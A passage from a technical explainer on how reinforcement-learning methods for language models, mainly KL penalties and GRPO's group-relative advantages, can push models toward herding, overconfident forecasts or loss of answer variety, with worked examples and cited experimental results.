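| Penalty strength β | Odds multiplied by | Trained model's chance of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
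| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

With β at 0.2, a model that always gives the correct answer receives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.92, for a net score of 0.08. A model that gives it 60% of the time scores 0.18. The stated objective therefore favors a model that is wrong 40% of the time, even though the checker makes no mistakes.

The formula describes the end point of ideal training. In practice, training can reinforce the rare answer only after it appears in a sample, and eight samples from this reference model would include it only 8% of the time. *SAGE* (2026) describes how training with this penalty neglects rare answers that would have earned a reward.

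*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares two ways of training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. One penalizes it for departing from a reference model, with penalties from 0.001 to 0.3, and the other rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. On a mathematics task, the model got at least one of eight attempts right 21% of the time with the strongest penalty and 82% with rehearsal. On a planning task where the reference model already gave varied answers, the strongest penalty did slightly better than rehearsal, with 83% against 80%, and preserved much more variety. The effect of staying close to the reference model evidently depends on how good and how varied its answers are.

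The penalty is less effective at preventing the loss of good answers. *ARMOR* (2026) points out that it penalizes a model for giving answers that are unlikely under the reference model, but not for dropping valid ones. If the reference model splits its answers evenly between two correct solutions, the penalty is only 0.69β for a trained model that gives just one of them. The penalty is 4.6β for a model that always gives an answer that had a 1% probability under the reference model.

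A model can stay close to its reference model without herding. In the original sales example, suppose the reference model's answers have the same distribution as the prior, centered on 100, and the reward for each answer is the logarithm of how likely a survey result of 120 would be if that answer were right. When β is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, and the trained model's answers center on the honest estimate of 110. They center on 105 when β is 3, which is herding, and on 115 when β is one third, which is exaggeration. A reward that only marks answers right or wrong isn't a log-likelihood, so the developer has no reason to expect a given β to weight the prior and the survey honestly.

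Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe the formula as a way of pooling two opinions, the reference model's and the reward's. The pooled result can be more extreme than either. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives an example in which 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, while the reference model chooses apples 90% of the time. If the reward model matches the human split exactly, the odds for apples are 7 to 3 in the reward and 9 to 1 in the reference model. With β equal to 1, the formula multiplies these odds to give 21 to 1, so the trained model chooses apples 95% of the time. A stronger penalty moves this figure back toward 90% and a weaker one moves it toward 100%, so no penalty strength yields 70%.

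Raters' taste for typical text makes this worse. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of the reference model's probability for the answer. By the formula in *Verbalized Sampling*, training then raises each reference probability to the power 1 + α/β before taking the rest of the reward into account. If two answers are equally good, the reference model splits 60/40 between them, and α is 0.1, the more typical answer ends up with 61% when β is 1, 69% when β is 0.1 and 92% when β is 0.02. (The weights estimated from HelpSteer cannot simply replace α here, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer.)

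A developer therefore can't remove both distortions by adjusting the penalty, because strengthening it keeps rare correct answers rare and weakening it gives the raters' preference for typical answers more influence.

### Win rates against a fixed answer

Developers can also train or rank a chatbot by how often a judge prefers its answers to those of one fixed rival. This win rate differs from the reference-model penalty, which depends on the probability the reference model assigns to an answer, regardless of the answer's quality.

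If the chatbot knows how good each of its possible answers is, competing against a fixed rival does not change which one is best, because a better answer always has a higher chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula. But the win rate ignores the margin of victory, which matters when the chatbot is unsure how good an answer will turn out to be. Vojnovic and Yun find that GRPO also ignores the margin when it samples two answers per prompt.

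Suppose a cautious answer always has a quality of 0, while a bold one is equally likely to have a quality of 2 or −2. Both average 0, so training a chatbot directly on quality would favor neither. Against a rival answer with a quality of 2, the bold answer wins 26% of the time and the cautious one 12%. Against a rival with a quality of −2, the bold answer wins 74% of the time and the cautious one 88%. If the cautious answer is also the conventional one, training a chatbot to win these comparisons would push it away from convention when the rival is strong and toward it when the rival is weak.

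The win rate can reward an answer for being close to the rival's in three situations. One is when forecasts are judged only by which number is closer to the outcome, as with the forecaster whose best choice was a number just above her rival's 105.

Ties can also make copying worthwhile. If the judge counts a tie as half a win, a chatbot that reproduces the fixed answer is guaranteed a score of 50%. A chatbot that wins 70% of the time on half of its prompts and 30% on the other half has an overall win rate of 50%. Copying the fixed answer on the prompts where it usually loses would raise that to 60%. To do this, it would need to have learned what the fixed answers look like and be able to roughly predict when it is likely to lose. The incentive disappears if the judge counts ties as losses, although a slightly improved copy may still do well.

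Finally, the judge may assume the fixed answer is correct and reward chatbots for giving similar answers, even when the fixed answer is wrong.

A fixed alternative can also push an uninformed advisor the other way, toward extreme answers. Hörner and Onuchic consider a judge who chooses between a single advisor and a fixed outside option, such as relying on nobody. She has no second answer for comparison, so she judges whether the advisor's answer is convincing on its own. An extreme answer that fits her own signal is stronger evidence of expertise than a moderate one, because an extreme guess would usually have conflicted with her signal. In equilibrium, the uninformed advisor therefore sometimes gives extreme answers more often than the truth warrants.

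## Group-relative advantages when each answer is scored on its own

A developer can also compare a chatbot's answer with other answers that the same chatbot gives to the same prompt. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method PPO trains a second model, about as large as the chatbot, to predict how well the chatbot will score, and uses the prediction as a baseline. GRPO instead uses the average score of several sampled answers as the baseline, so it doesn't need this second model.

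### How GRPO works

For each prompt, GRPO goes through five steps:

1. Sample a group of answers from the current model. DeepSeek sampled 64 per question for DeepSeekMath, and 16 for the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).
2. Score each answer.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score.
4. Usually, divide the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
5. Make answers with a positive result more probable and answers with a negative result less probable.

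The result of step 4 is the group-relative advantage. For answer *i*, with score *r*ᵢ, it is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average score in the group) / (standard deviation of scores in the group).

Suppose the correct answer to a math question is 15, and the model's four sampled answers are 12, 12, 12 and 15. A checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.

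| Answer | Score | Score minus average | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (three times) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 15 (once) | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |

"Group-relative" means that GRPO compares each answer's score with the group's average score. It doesn't reward answers for resembling the group. GRPO never calculates the average answer, which is 12.75 here, or uses the fact that 12 is the most common answer. The three answers that agree become less probable, and the one that disagrees becomes more probable. If 12 had been correct, the three would have become more probable, but only because they were correct.

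The same is true of numerical forecasts. Suppose a model forecasts sales of 100, 102, 104 and 118, sales turn out to be 120, and each forecast's score is minus its squared error. The scores are −400, −324, −256 and −4, with an average of −246. The forecast of 118 is the furthest from the other three and gets the only positive advantage, +242 before dividing by the group's standard deviation.

For R1's math and coding questions, a program checked each answer against a known solution or ran the code on test cases. For general prompts, DeepSeek used a reward model trained on comparisons that another DeepSeek model had judged. The reward model also scored each answer separately, so any preference for conventional answers would not have come from the group average.

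### Why subtracting the average is harmless

The average score depends slightly on the answer it is compared with, because it includes that answer's own score. A short calculation shows that this does not change the direction of training.

Let *g*ᵢ be the change to the model's parameters that makes answer *i* more probable. Without a baseline, the update is the average of *r*ᵢ*g*ᵢ over the *G* answers in the group. Subtracting the group's average score turns each term into

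(1 − 1/*G*) *r*ᵢ*g*ᵢ − (1/*G*) × (sum of the other answers' scores) × *g*ᵢ.

The model samples the answers independently, and each score depends only on its own answer, so the other answers' scores are independent of *g*ᵢ. Because probabilities must add up to one, *g*ᵢ averages zero. The second part therefore averages zero too, which leaves the original update multiplied by 1 − 1/*G*. The expected update keeps its direction but shrinks to three quarters of its original size with four answers, and to 94% with 16.

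*Le Critique* (2026) gives the same factor for converting the leave-one-out advantage, which compares each answer only with the others, to GRPO's advantage before it is divided by the standard deviation. In the math example, the correct answer scores 1 above the average of the other three, and three quarters of that is the 0.75 in the table.

Forecasts need one more step, because the same event determines all the scores in a group. If the event happens, every high forecast scores well. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles this by considering each outcome separately. Once the outcome is fixed, the sampled forecasts are still independent, so the calculation works for that outcome and therefore for the average over outcomes. With a proper scoring rule, the average update still favors honest forecasts.

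The argument fails if one answer can change another's score, as it can when answers are rewarded for matching the group's majority. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) studies rewards that depend on the rest of the group.

### Dividing by the standard deviation when answers are right or wrong

If a prompt has a fixed correct answer, dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change which answer scores highest. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, with large groups, GRPO then maximizes (2/π) arcsin √*p*, where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. That quantity increases with *p*, so on any single prompt the model does best by always being correct.

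However, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. The weight on a small improvement is proportional to 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, so raising that chance by one percentage point counts about five times as much at 1% as at 50%.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that in a group of 16, a single correct answer has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct answer when half the group is correct. This is the opposite of herding, since a correct answer gets the most encouragement when few others in the group share it. But a lucky guess that the checker marks as correct gets the same boost.

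### Dividing by the standard deviation when outcomes are uncertain

Forecasts are different because even the best possible forecast sometimes scores badly. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and the model samples two forecasts, 75% and 85%. Both are equally far from the true probability, so a proper score should not favor either on average.

| | If the event happens (80%) | If it does not (20%) | Average |
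|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 85% over 75% in Brier score | +0.04 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Advantage of 85% after dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

The 85% forecast often wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1, so the occasional large loss counts no more than a small one. Training then favors 85%, for much the same reason that Ann did better with an extreme forecast when only the winner got a prize.

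Ye and colleagues derive a general formula for large groups. At any point in training, the average update is the one that a proper score would give if the outcomes had different probabilities. To find this effective target, divide each outcome's true probability by the standard deviation of the scores when that outcome occurs, then rescale the results to add up to one. (GRPO usually adds a very small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) If the true probability is 0.8, and scores are twice as spread out when the event fails, the target is

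(0.8/1) / (0.8/1 + 0.2/2) = 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89.

When the sampled forecasts cluster tightly around 67%, their Brier scores are twice as spread out after a failure as after a success. More generally, for forecasts close to *p*, the spread is proportional to 1 − *p* if the event happens and to *p* if it does not. The target's odds are then the true odds multiplied by the odds of the model's current forecasts. The logarithmic score gives the same result for tight clusters.

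| Current forecasts cluster around | Effective target when the truth is 80% |
|---|---|
| 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 67% | 89% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 94% | 98% |

Training pushes a model from its honest forecast of 80% toward 94%, and by the time the model reaches 94%, the target has moved to 98%. When the group's forecasts are close together, the scores divided by the group's spread depend mainly on which forecasts were higher and whether the event happened. Training therefore in effect scores the model by the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A similar rule led the forecaster in the Metaculus example to understate the chance of rolling a six.

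The distortion does not always make forecasts more extreme. In the first row of the table, the model's forecasts are far too low and the target is only 67%, though it will rise as the forecasts do. Ye and colleagues show that with more than two outcomes, dividing can sharpen the forecast, flatten it or shift probability between outcomes. For example, suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and scores are twice as spread out when the first occurs. The targets become 33%, 40% and 27%, so the most likely outcome no longer has the highest target.

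As Ann's case showed, a forecast that is too extreme can still result from herding. If the market price were 95%, a forecaster who believed the probability was 80% but reported 94% would be herding.

### How much dividing by the standard deviation distorts forecasts

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested the effect for yes-or-no outcomes. They first simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own true rate of "yes" answers. A minimal model learned to choose a probability between 1% and 99% for each category, with the logarithmic score as its reward.

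With standard GRPO, the model ended up predicting 99% for every category with a true rate above one half and 1% for every category below it. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was 0.239. Removing the division by the standard deviation reduced it to 0.002. The larger error is about what we should expect, because the true rates were drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Those above one half average about 75%, so always predicting 99% for them misses by about 24 percentage points.

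They also trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on results from a real experiment that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the activity of individual genes. The model estimated the chance that reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a specified pattern of gene activity in the cell. They used four answers per prompt in training and tested the model on genes it had not seen.

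| Method | Calibration error, simulated questions | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without dividing | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| Leave-one-out baseline | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly changed because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast is on, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

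The other three methods gave well-calibrated forecasts, which points to dividing by the standard deviation as the cause. A careful developer might get an error smaller than 0.292, though, because Bereket and Leskovec evaluated all four CRISPR models at the same late stage of training, long after standard GRPO's validation score had started falling. They chose that stage to see what continued GRPO training would lead to.

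Ye and colleagues ran a similar comparison on real-world events with several possible outcomes. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a publicly available language model, to search a dated news archive and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. They trained one pair of models on the Brier score and another on the logarithmic score, dividing by the standard deviation for only one model in each pair. They then tested each model on 230 later events, with 3,188 forecasts per model. The table gives the Brier scores, which here run from 0 to 2 because they sum the squared errors over all possible outcomes.

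| Score used in training | With dividing | Without dividing |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with GRPO's usual division left the forecasts worse than no training at all.

Some of the damage in the first pair came from unusable answers, which got the worst possible score. The model trained with dividing gave 121 of these and the other gave 3. Leaving them out roughly halves the gap between the two models. In the second pair there were only 10 and 13 unusable answers, so they can't explain that gap. The forecasts had also become too extreme. When Ye and colleagues compared only the forecasts that were valid for both models in a pair, they still found significant differences, though none in how often the model's top choice was right.

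The formula for the effective target assumes that all forecasts in a group use the same evidence, but these models ran separate searches and often read different articles. The experiment suggests that the problem persists even when the evidence differs. When Ye and colleagues trained the model for longer without dividing, its Brier score improved to 0.626, about the same as the 0.624 of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had been much stronger than their model before this training.

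### Easy and hard prompts

Even without dividing, GRPO may appear to undervalue rare correct answers. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies groups that contain both right and wrong answers. The model learns nothing from other groups, because their answers all have the same score and every advantage is zero.

When a model answers a hard question correctly 10% of the time, a correct answer scores 0.90 above the model's true average and a wrong answer scores 0.10 below it. But if GRPO samples four answers and gets a mix of correct and wrong ones, the correct answers raise the group's average. A correct answer's expected advantage is then only 0.68, and a wrong answer's is −0.28. On an easy question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time, a wrong answer's expected advantage is −0.68 instead of −0.90, and a correct answer's is 0.28 instead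 of 0.10.

This apparent bias toward the model's usual answer, which is wrong on a hard question and right on an easy one, disappears once we include groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. A wrong answer to the hard question is in an all-wrong group 73% of the time and then gets no penalty. Its average penalty over all groups is 0.075, three quarters of 0.10. The average advantage of a correct answer is 0.675, three quarters of 0.90. Both reductions match the earlier calculation for a group of four, and they leave the direction of training unchanged.

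Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the group average is unbiased when all groups count. Discarding groups in which every answer got the same score cannot push training toward a common answer on a given prompt, because those groups don't affect the update. If a developer replaces them with new groups that have mixed scores, very easy and very hard prompts get more weight relative to the rest.

Their remedy reweights answers by how hard the prompt is for the model. It improved results on five mathematical benchmarks when they added it to GRPO and related methods. Giving hard prompts more weight may be useful even though GRPO's average update already points in the right direction.

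### What GRPO does to small preferences

GRPO usually penalizes departures from a reference model, and Vojnovic and Yun work out where training with this penalty settles. The standard formula for training with such a penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β). In GRPO's formula, the multiplier is 1/(1 − *x*), where *x* is the answer's expected advantage divided by β. The formulas differ because GRPO adjusts rewards relative to the group and because its penalty acts like a KL divergence in the reverse direction.

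Consider again a reference model that gives the correct answer 1% of the time and a common wrong answer 99% of the time. The table shows how often the trained model would give the correct answer under each formula:

| Penalty strength β | Standard formula | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 51% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% | 96% |
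| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% | 99% |

The pull toward the common wrong answer is mostly weaker in GRPO, except when the penalty is small. DeepSeek used a penalty coefficient β of 0.04 for DeepSeekMath and 0.001 for R1. With 0.04, the correct answer would end up with a probability of at least 96%, even in groups of two. This again assumes that training lasts long enough to find the correct answer.

The same property is risky when the reward reflects taste. Suppose a reward model always scores a conventional answer 0.1 higher than an unconventional one, and nothing else affects the scores. If the reference model gives the conventional answer 10% of the time and β is 0.04, the standard formula raises this to 58%. GRPO with groups of two raises it to 96%, whether the gap is 0.1 or 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. In practice, other differences between answers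 also affect their scores, which would weaken the effect.

GRPO can therefore turn a slight but consistent preference for either conventional or unconventional answers into near-uniformity. Vojnovic and Yun show that when GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it optimizes average reward in the same way as standard preference training, so the size of the reward gap between answers matters again.

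### Common solutions gain faster

GRPO does favor common answers in one way, because the model samples them more often. Suppose a model gives correct solution A 50% of the time, correct solution B 5% of the time and a wrong solution 45% of the time. If correct solutions earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.55, and both A and B are 0.45 above it. But A is sampled ten times as often, so the average update raises its logit (the internal score behind its probability) ten times as much. A's lead over B therefore grows even though both earn the same reward.

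*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found this pattern in a trained model. GRPO was more likely to raise the probability of correct solutions that were already common, and rarely did so for the rarest ones. In *ReCo*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) attribute the concentration partly to repeated sampling and partly to a factor in GRPO's update that strengthens word choices as they become more likely.

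To measure the loss of variety, they gave models 64 attempts at each problem and calculated the share of problems solved at least once, averaged over five mathematical benchmarks. Training with GRPO reduced this share from 59.7% to 46.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A modified version of GRPO, which gives less weight to solutions the model often produces and also changes how it weights word choices, reached 57.5%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO barely changed the share, from 68.4% to 69.0%, while the modified version raised it to 72.6%.

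The effect of repeated sampling would also occur with a fixed baseline or none, so it does not come from the comparison with the group. It is also better evidence about methods than about conclusions, because different solutions to a math problem can lead to the same final answer. But it could narrow an advisor's conclusions if a question had several equally good answers, such as two investment funds a client could reasonably choose between.

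Frequent sampling also makes common answers that score badly decline faster. In the example with solutions A and B, the wrong solution's internal score falls by more than A's rises, because the model gives the wrong solution 45% of the time and that solution scores 0.55 below the average.

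## Group-relative advantages when the score depends on the other answers

Subtracting the group's average is harmless only if no answer affects another's score. Developers who want a model's answers to vary now often use rewards that break this condition.

### Why developers reward variety

Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, observe that language models often repeat the same few answers when many are valid. Training on correctness can make this repetition worse. Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), in *MaD-RL*, first prepared a small model to write its math solutions about equally often in five languages, then trained it with GRPO on correctness alone. After that training, the model wrote mostly in Chinese on one set of problems and mostly in Spanish on another.

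Repetition is a particular problem when a model is supposed to represent public opinion. GlobalOpinionQA is a dataset of survey questions with the share of people in each country who gave each answer. According to *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), no answer has more than 60% support in 56.8% of the dataset's question–country pairs. A model that always gave the most popular answer would leave out the views of at least 40% of respondents in each of those pairs.

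Developers have tried several kinds of reward:

- **Distance.** The method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), called DARLING, combines an answer's quality with how much its meaning differs from the other answers in the group.
- **Rarity.** Anschel and colleagues penalize an answer according to the share of the group that gave it. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) counts how many stories in the group have the same genre, style or tone.
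- **Matching a target.** In one version of their method, Kulkarni and colleagues take the share of answers they want in a category and subtract the share the group actually produced.

A bonus for rarity can reward mistakes, because a rare wrong answer may outscore a common right one. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) avoids this by giving extra weight only to rare strategies that reach a correct answer.

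All these rewards make an answer's score depend on the other answers in its group. If a group contains three detective stories and a romance, replacing the romance with a fourth detective story lowers the scores of the other three.

### Beating the groupmates

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, by Gao, Shi and colleagues, analyzes the use of such rewards with GRPO. Suppose one of four answers raises the reward of each of the other three by 0.1. The group's total reward rises by 0.3. But GRPO compares the answer with the other three, whose average has risen by 0.1, so it scores 0.1 lower relative to them. In effect, GRPO gives the 0.3 gain a weight of −1/3.

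In a group of size *K*, apart from a constant factor, the average update reinforces each answer according to

(its own expected reward) − (1/(*K* − 1)) × (its effect on the total reward of its groupmates).

Maximizing the group's average reward would require a weight of +1 on the second term. GRPO instead reverses the sign of the effect on others, so an answer can gain by lowering the other answers' rewards. The group-relative advantages always add up to zero, so the answers compete with one another.

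A developer might want each answer to earn as much reward as it can while the others stay fixed, rather than to maximize the group's total reward. An answer's effect on the others' rewards should then have a weight of zero, so GRPO's negative weight does not fit this aim either.

The problem is easiest to see with two answers. Suppose both have a quality of 0.8 and the reward is quality × (1 + 2 × distance), where distance is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they are the same.

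| The two answers | Reward of each | Group average | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differ | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Are the same | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The pair that differs earns three times as much, but GRPO learns nothing from it.

If the qualities are 0.9 and 0.7 instead, the bonus for variety does harm. Without it, the advantages would be +0.1 and −0.1. With it, two different answers score 2.7 and 2.1, so their advantages are +0.3 and −0.3, which triples the pressure to drop the second answer.

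### How much of the bonus survives

Larger groups keep part of the bonus. Suppose the bonus is added to quality and depends on an answer's average distance from its groupmates. Because distance is mutual, an answer that earns an extra 1 by standing apart also raises its groupmates' rewards by a total of 1. The group's total reward rises by 2, but GRPO credits the answer with only 1 − 1/(*K* − 1).

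| Group size | Gain to the group | Gain that GRPO counts | Share of the bonus that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 2 | 6/7 | 3/7 |

The share never reaches one half, because even in a very large group GRPO would only stop penalizing an answer for helping the others, and would still give it no credit for the help. Anschel and colleagues argued that the usual subtraction introduces no bias, but by this formula, their penalty on common answers kept 15/31 of its weight in groups of 32.

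Gao and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen3.5-9B, a publicly available language model, by having it choose among four options with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reward for each choice was its quality plus a bonus equal to the share of the group's other choices that differed from it. The group's average reward is highest when the model picks the best option 54% of the time and spreads the rest over the other three. After GRPO training with groups of two, the model picked the best option every time, even when the bonus was five times as large. It picked the best option 88% of the time with groups of four and 80% with groups of eight. These results were all very close to the theory's predictions.

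### From public opinion to the majority answer

In a larger experiment, Gao and colleagues asked the same model to answer GlobalOpinionQA questions as a randomly selected adult from a given country. An ideal model would give each answer as often as people in that country do. The reward for an answer was twice the share of people who gave it, minus the share of the other answers in the group that matched it.

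Suppose 60% of a country says yes and 40% says no. If the model samples one yes and one no, their rewards are 1.2 and 0.8, so yes becomes more probable. If both samples are the same, the penalty for repetition lowers both rewards equally and the advantages are zero. With groups of two, yes can therefore only become more probable, and the model ends up always saying yes. It would settle at 80% yes with groups of four, 73% with groups of eight and 70% with very large groups, according to the formula Gao and colleagues derive.

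They trained on 32,372 question–country pairs for 200 steps, and tested on 1,154 pairs from 510 questions that the model had not seen. They measured error by squaring the gap between the model's share and the public's share for each answer and summing the squares. The untrained model's error was 0.20.

| Training method | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
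| No group average subtracted | 0.13 | – | – |
| Corrected method (Team-GRPO) | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

On 97% of the test pairs, the GRPO model trained with groups of two gave the same answer at least 90% of the time. It had collapsed onto the majority answer, although the reward was designed to make it reproduce the whole spread of opinion. Dividing by the standard deviation made no real difference, with an error of 0.51. If the group average is not subtracted, the expected update is the same at every group size, so that method needed only one run.

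Larger groups reduced GRPO's error, but it remained more than twice that of the corrected method. An advisor trained with GRPO would overstate how many people hold the majority view.

### Fewer answers to open-ended questions

NoveltyBench tests whether a model can give several good answers to an open-ended prompt. It collects ten answers, counts how many are meaningfully different, and calculates a "utility" by adding up the quality of each answer that differs from the earlier ones, with less weight on later answers. Gao and colleagues trained the model on 4,000 other prompts, using the reward from the two-answer example with a finer measure of distance, and tested it on 400 NoveltyBench prompts. They averaged the results over three training runs for each method and group size.

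| Model | Different answers out of ten | Utility of the set | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

GRPO improved the first answer the most, so a developer who looked at one answer at a time would have preferred it. But when asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the GRPO model trained with groups of two gave 23 in seven of ten attempts, while the Team-GRPO model produced six different primes.

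Increasing the bonus made GRPO's answers more alike, as the example with qualities of 0.9 and 0.7 suggests it would. When Gao and colleagues raised the bonus's weight from 0.25 to 2 with groups of two, the average distance between answers fell from 0.193 to 0.147 under GRPO but rose from 0.166 to 0.249 under Team-GRPO.

The untrained model already gave about as many different answers as the Team-GRPO models, so the correction mostly prevented a loss of variety while training raised quality. A different language model, which judged answers to 100 of the prompts, also scored Team-GRPO higher than GRPO on variety and utility.

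The GRPO model converged on whatever the reward model scored highest. That is herding only if the highest-scoring answer is also the conventional one.

### Why a shared prize has the opposite effect

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's contest, a forecaster who moved away from the consensus gained by sharing the prize with fewer rivals. With a bonus for variety, an answer that moves away from the consensus raises other answers' rewards as well as its own. GRPO measures each answer's reward against the group average, so the increase in the others' rewards reduces that answer's advantage.

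GRPO can also encourage variety if correct answers split a fixed reward. Suppose a model samples ten predictions of an election that candidate X has a 70% chance of winning and candidate Y a 30% chance, and the correct predictions split a reward of 1 equally. If nine samples predict X and one predicts Y, the expected reward is 0.7/9, or about 0.08, for each X prediction and 0.3 for the Y prediction. The average is 0.1, so training makes Y more common. This stops at about seven X's and three Y's, when every prediction has an expected reward of 0.1. The model then predicts Y about 30% of the time, even though X is more likely to win.

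Because the total prize is nearly fixed, whatever one answer gains, the others lose, so GRPO's negative weight strengthens the incentive instead of canceling it. Gao and colleagues also analyzed a reward that gives each distinct valid answer one point, split among the samples that gave it. GRPO reached the best possible result with groups of four and eight, but only 61% of it with groups of two. In a group of two, identical valid answers get half a point each and different ones get a full point each, so the advantages are again zero.

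The human forecasters in the contest have different surveys, and each moves away from the shared prior of 100, but a model's sampled answers to one prompt all start from the same information. If the model's honest sales forecast is 110, a shared prize would spread its answers on both sides of 110 and leave their average roughly unchanged.

### Rewarding rank within the group

Some developers replace an answer's score with its rank. In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) give the best answer in a group an advantage of +2 and the worst −2, and space the others evenly between. They reason that because reward models are trained on comparisons, their scores are more reliable for ranking two answers than for measuring the gap between them.

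They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with groups of eight answers and used GPT-5 to compare the results with standard GRPO. For the largest model, GPT-5 preferred the rank-trained version's summaries in 52% to 61% of comparisons, depending on the training stage and sampling settings. For chat, the range was 46% to 59%. The rank-trained models often matched GRPO's best reward in about half as many steps.

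If each answer has a fixed score, ranking doesn't change which answer is best, so ranking alone creates no pull toward the consensus. But like GRPO with groups of two, ranking ignores how far apart the scores are, so it strengthens any slight but consistent preference for conventional answers.

Ranking can also limit the damage when a reward model's scores are misleading. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained an image generator on each image's win rate against the others in its group. Training on raw scores had made the images drift toward a dark style. Converting the same scores into win rates greatly reduced the drift.

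When the outcome is uncertain, ranking can distort forecasts. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model samples forecasts of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the event happens, the 90% forecast is closest and gets an advantage of +2. If it doesn't, that forecast gets −2. Its average advantage is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = +1.2, compared with +0.4 for the honest forecast of 80%. Training would keep pushing the model toward 100%.

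The same rule gives an advisor no reason to misreport its sales forecast. A forecast of 110 has a better than even chance of beating any other number, because sales are equally likely to fall on either side of it. For example, it is closer than 115 whenever sales are below 112.5, and the chance of that is 57%. With evenly spaced ranks, an answer's score depends on how many groupmates it beats, so 110 also has the best average rank. Rewarding only first place would spread the forecasts out, because an answer that rarely won could still score better by not having to share the reward.

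### Crediting what an answer adds

Gao and colleagues correct GRPO by calculating how much the group's average reward changes when an answer joins it, and multiplying this by the group size. They call the method Team-GRPO. For groups of three or more, the advantage of answer *k* is

*A*ₖ = *R*(whole group) − (*K*/(*K* − 1)) × *R*(group without answer *k*),

where *R* is the total reward, recalculated as if the remaining answers were the whole group. The second term does not depend on answer *k*, so it works as an ordinary baseline.

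Suppose a group contains three identical detective stories and a romance, all of equal quality, and each story gets a bonus equal to the share of its groupmates that differ from it. Each detective story gets 1/3 and the romance gets 1, for a total of 2. Without the romance, the total would be 0, so the romance has an advantage of +2. Without one detective story, the total would still be 2, which is multiplied by 4/3 to scale it from three stories to four, so each detective story has an advantage of 2 − (4/3) × 2 = −0.67. Comparing each story's reward with the average of the other three would give the romance only +0.67 and each detective story only −0.22.

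In a group of two, removing one answer leaves nothing to compare the other with. Team-GRPO instead takes the pair's total reward and subtracts an estimate based on the other answer and typical answers in the batch. In the first two-answer example, the total is 4.8 if the answers differ and 1.6 if they match. If the estimate is 3.2, both answers get an advantage of +1.6 when they differ and −1.6 when they match.

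For rewards based on pairwise distances, the correction adds a little arithmetic and no extra model calls. If a judge has to score the set as a whole, each group needs *K* more judgments, one for each answer left out. The correction also makes the updates noisier. In one calculation, their variance was 5.3 times that of the leave-one-out method for groups of three, and about 1.1 to 2.1 times for the larger group sizes that Gao and colleagues examined. Averaging over more prompts reduces this noise but does not remove GRPO's bias.

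### When a larger bonus is enough

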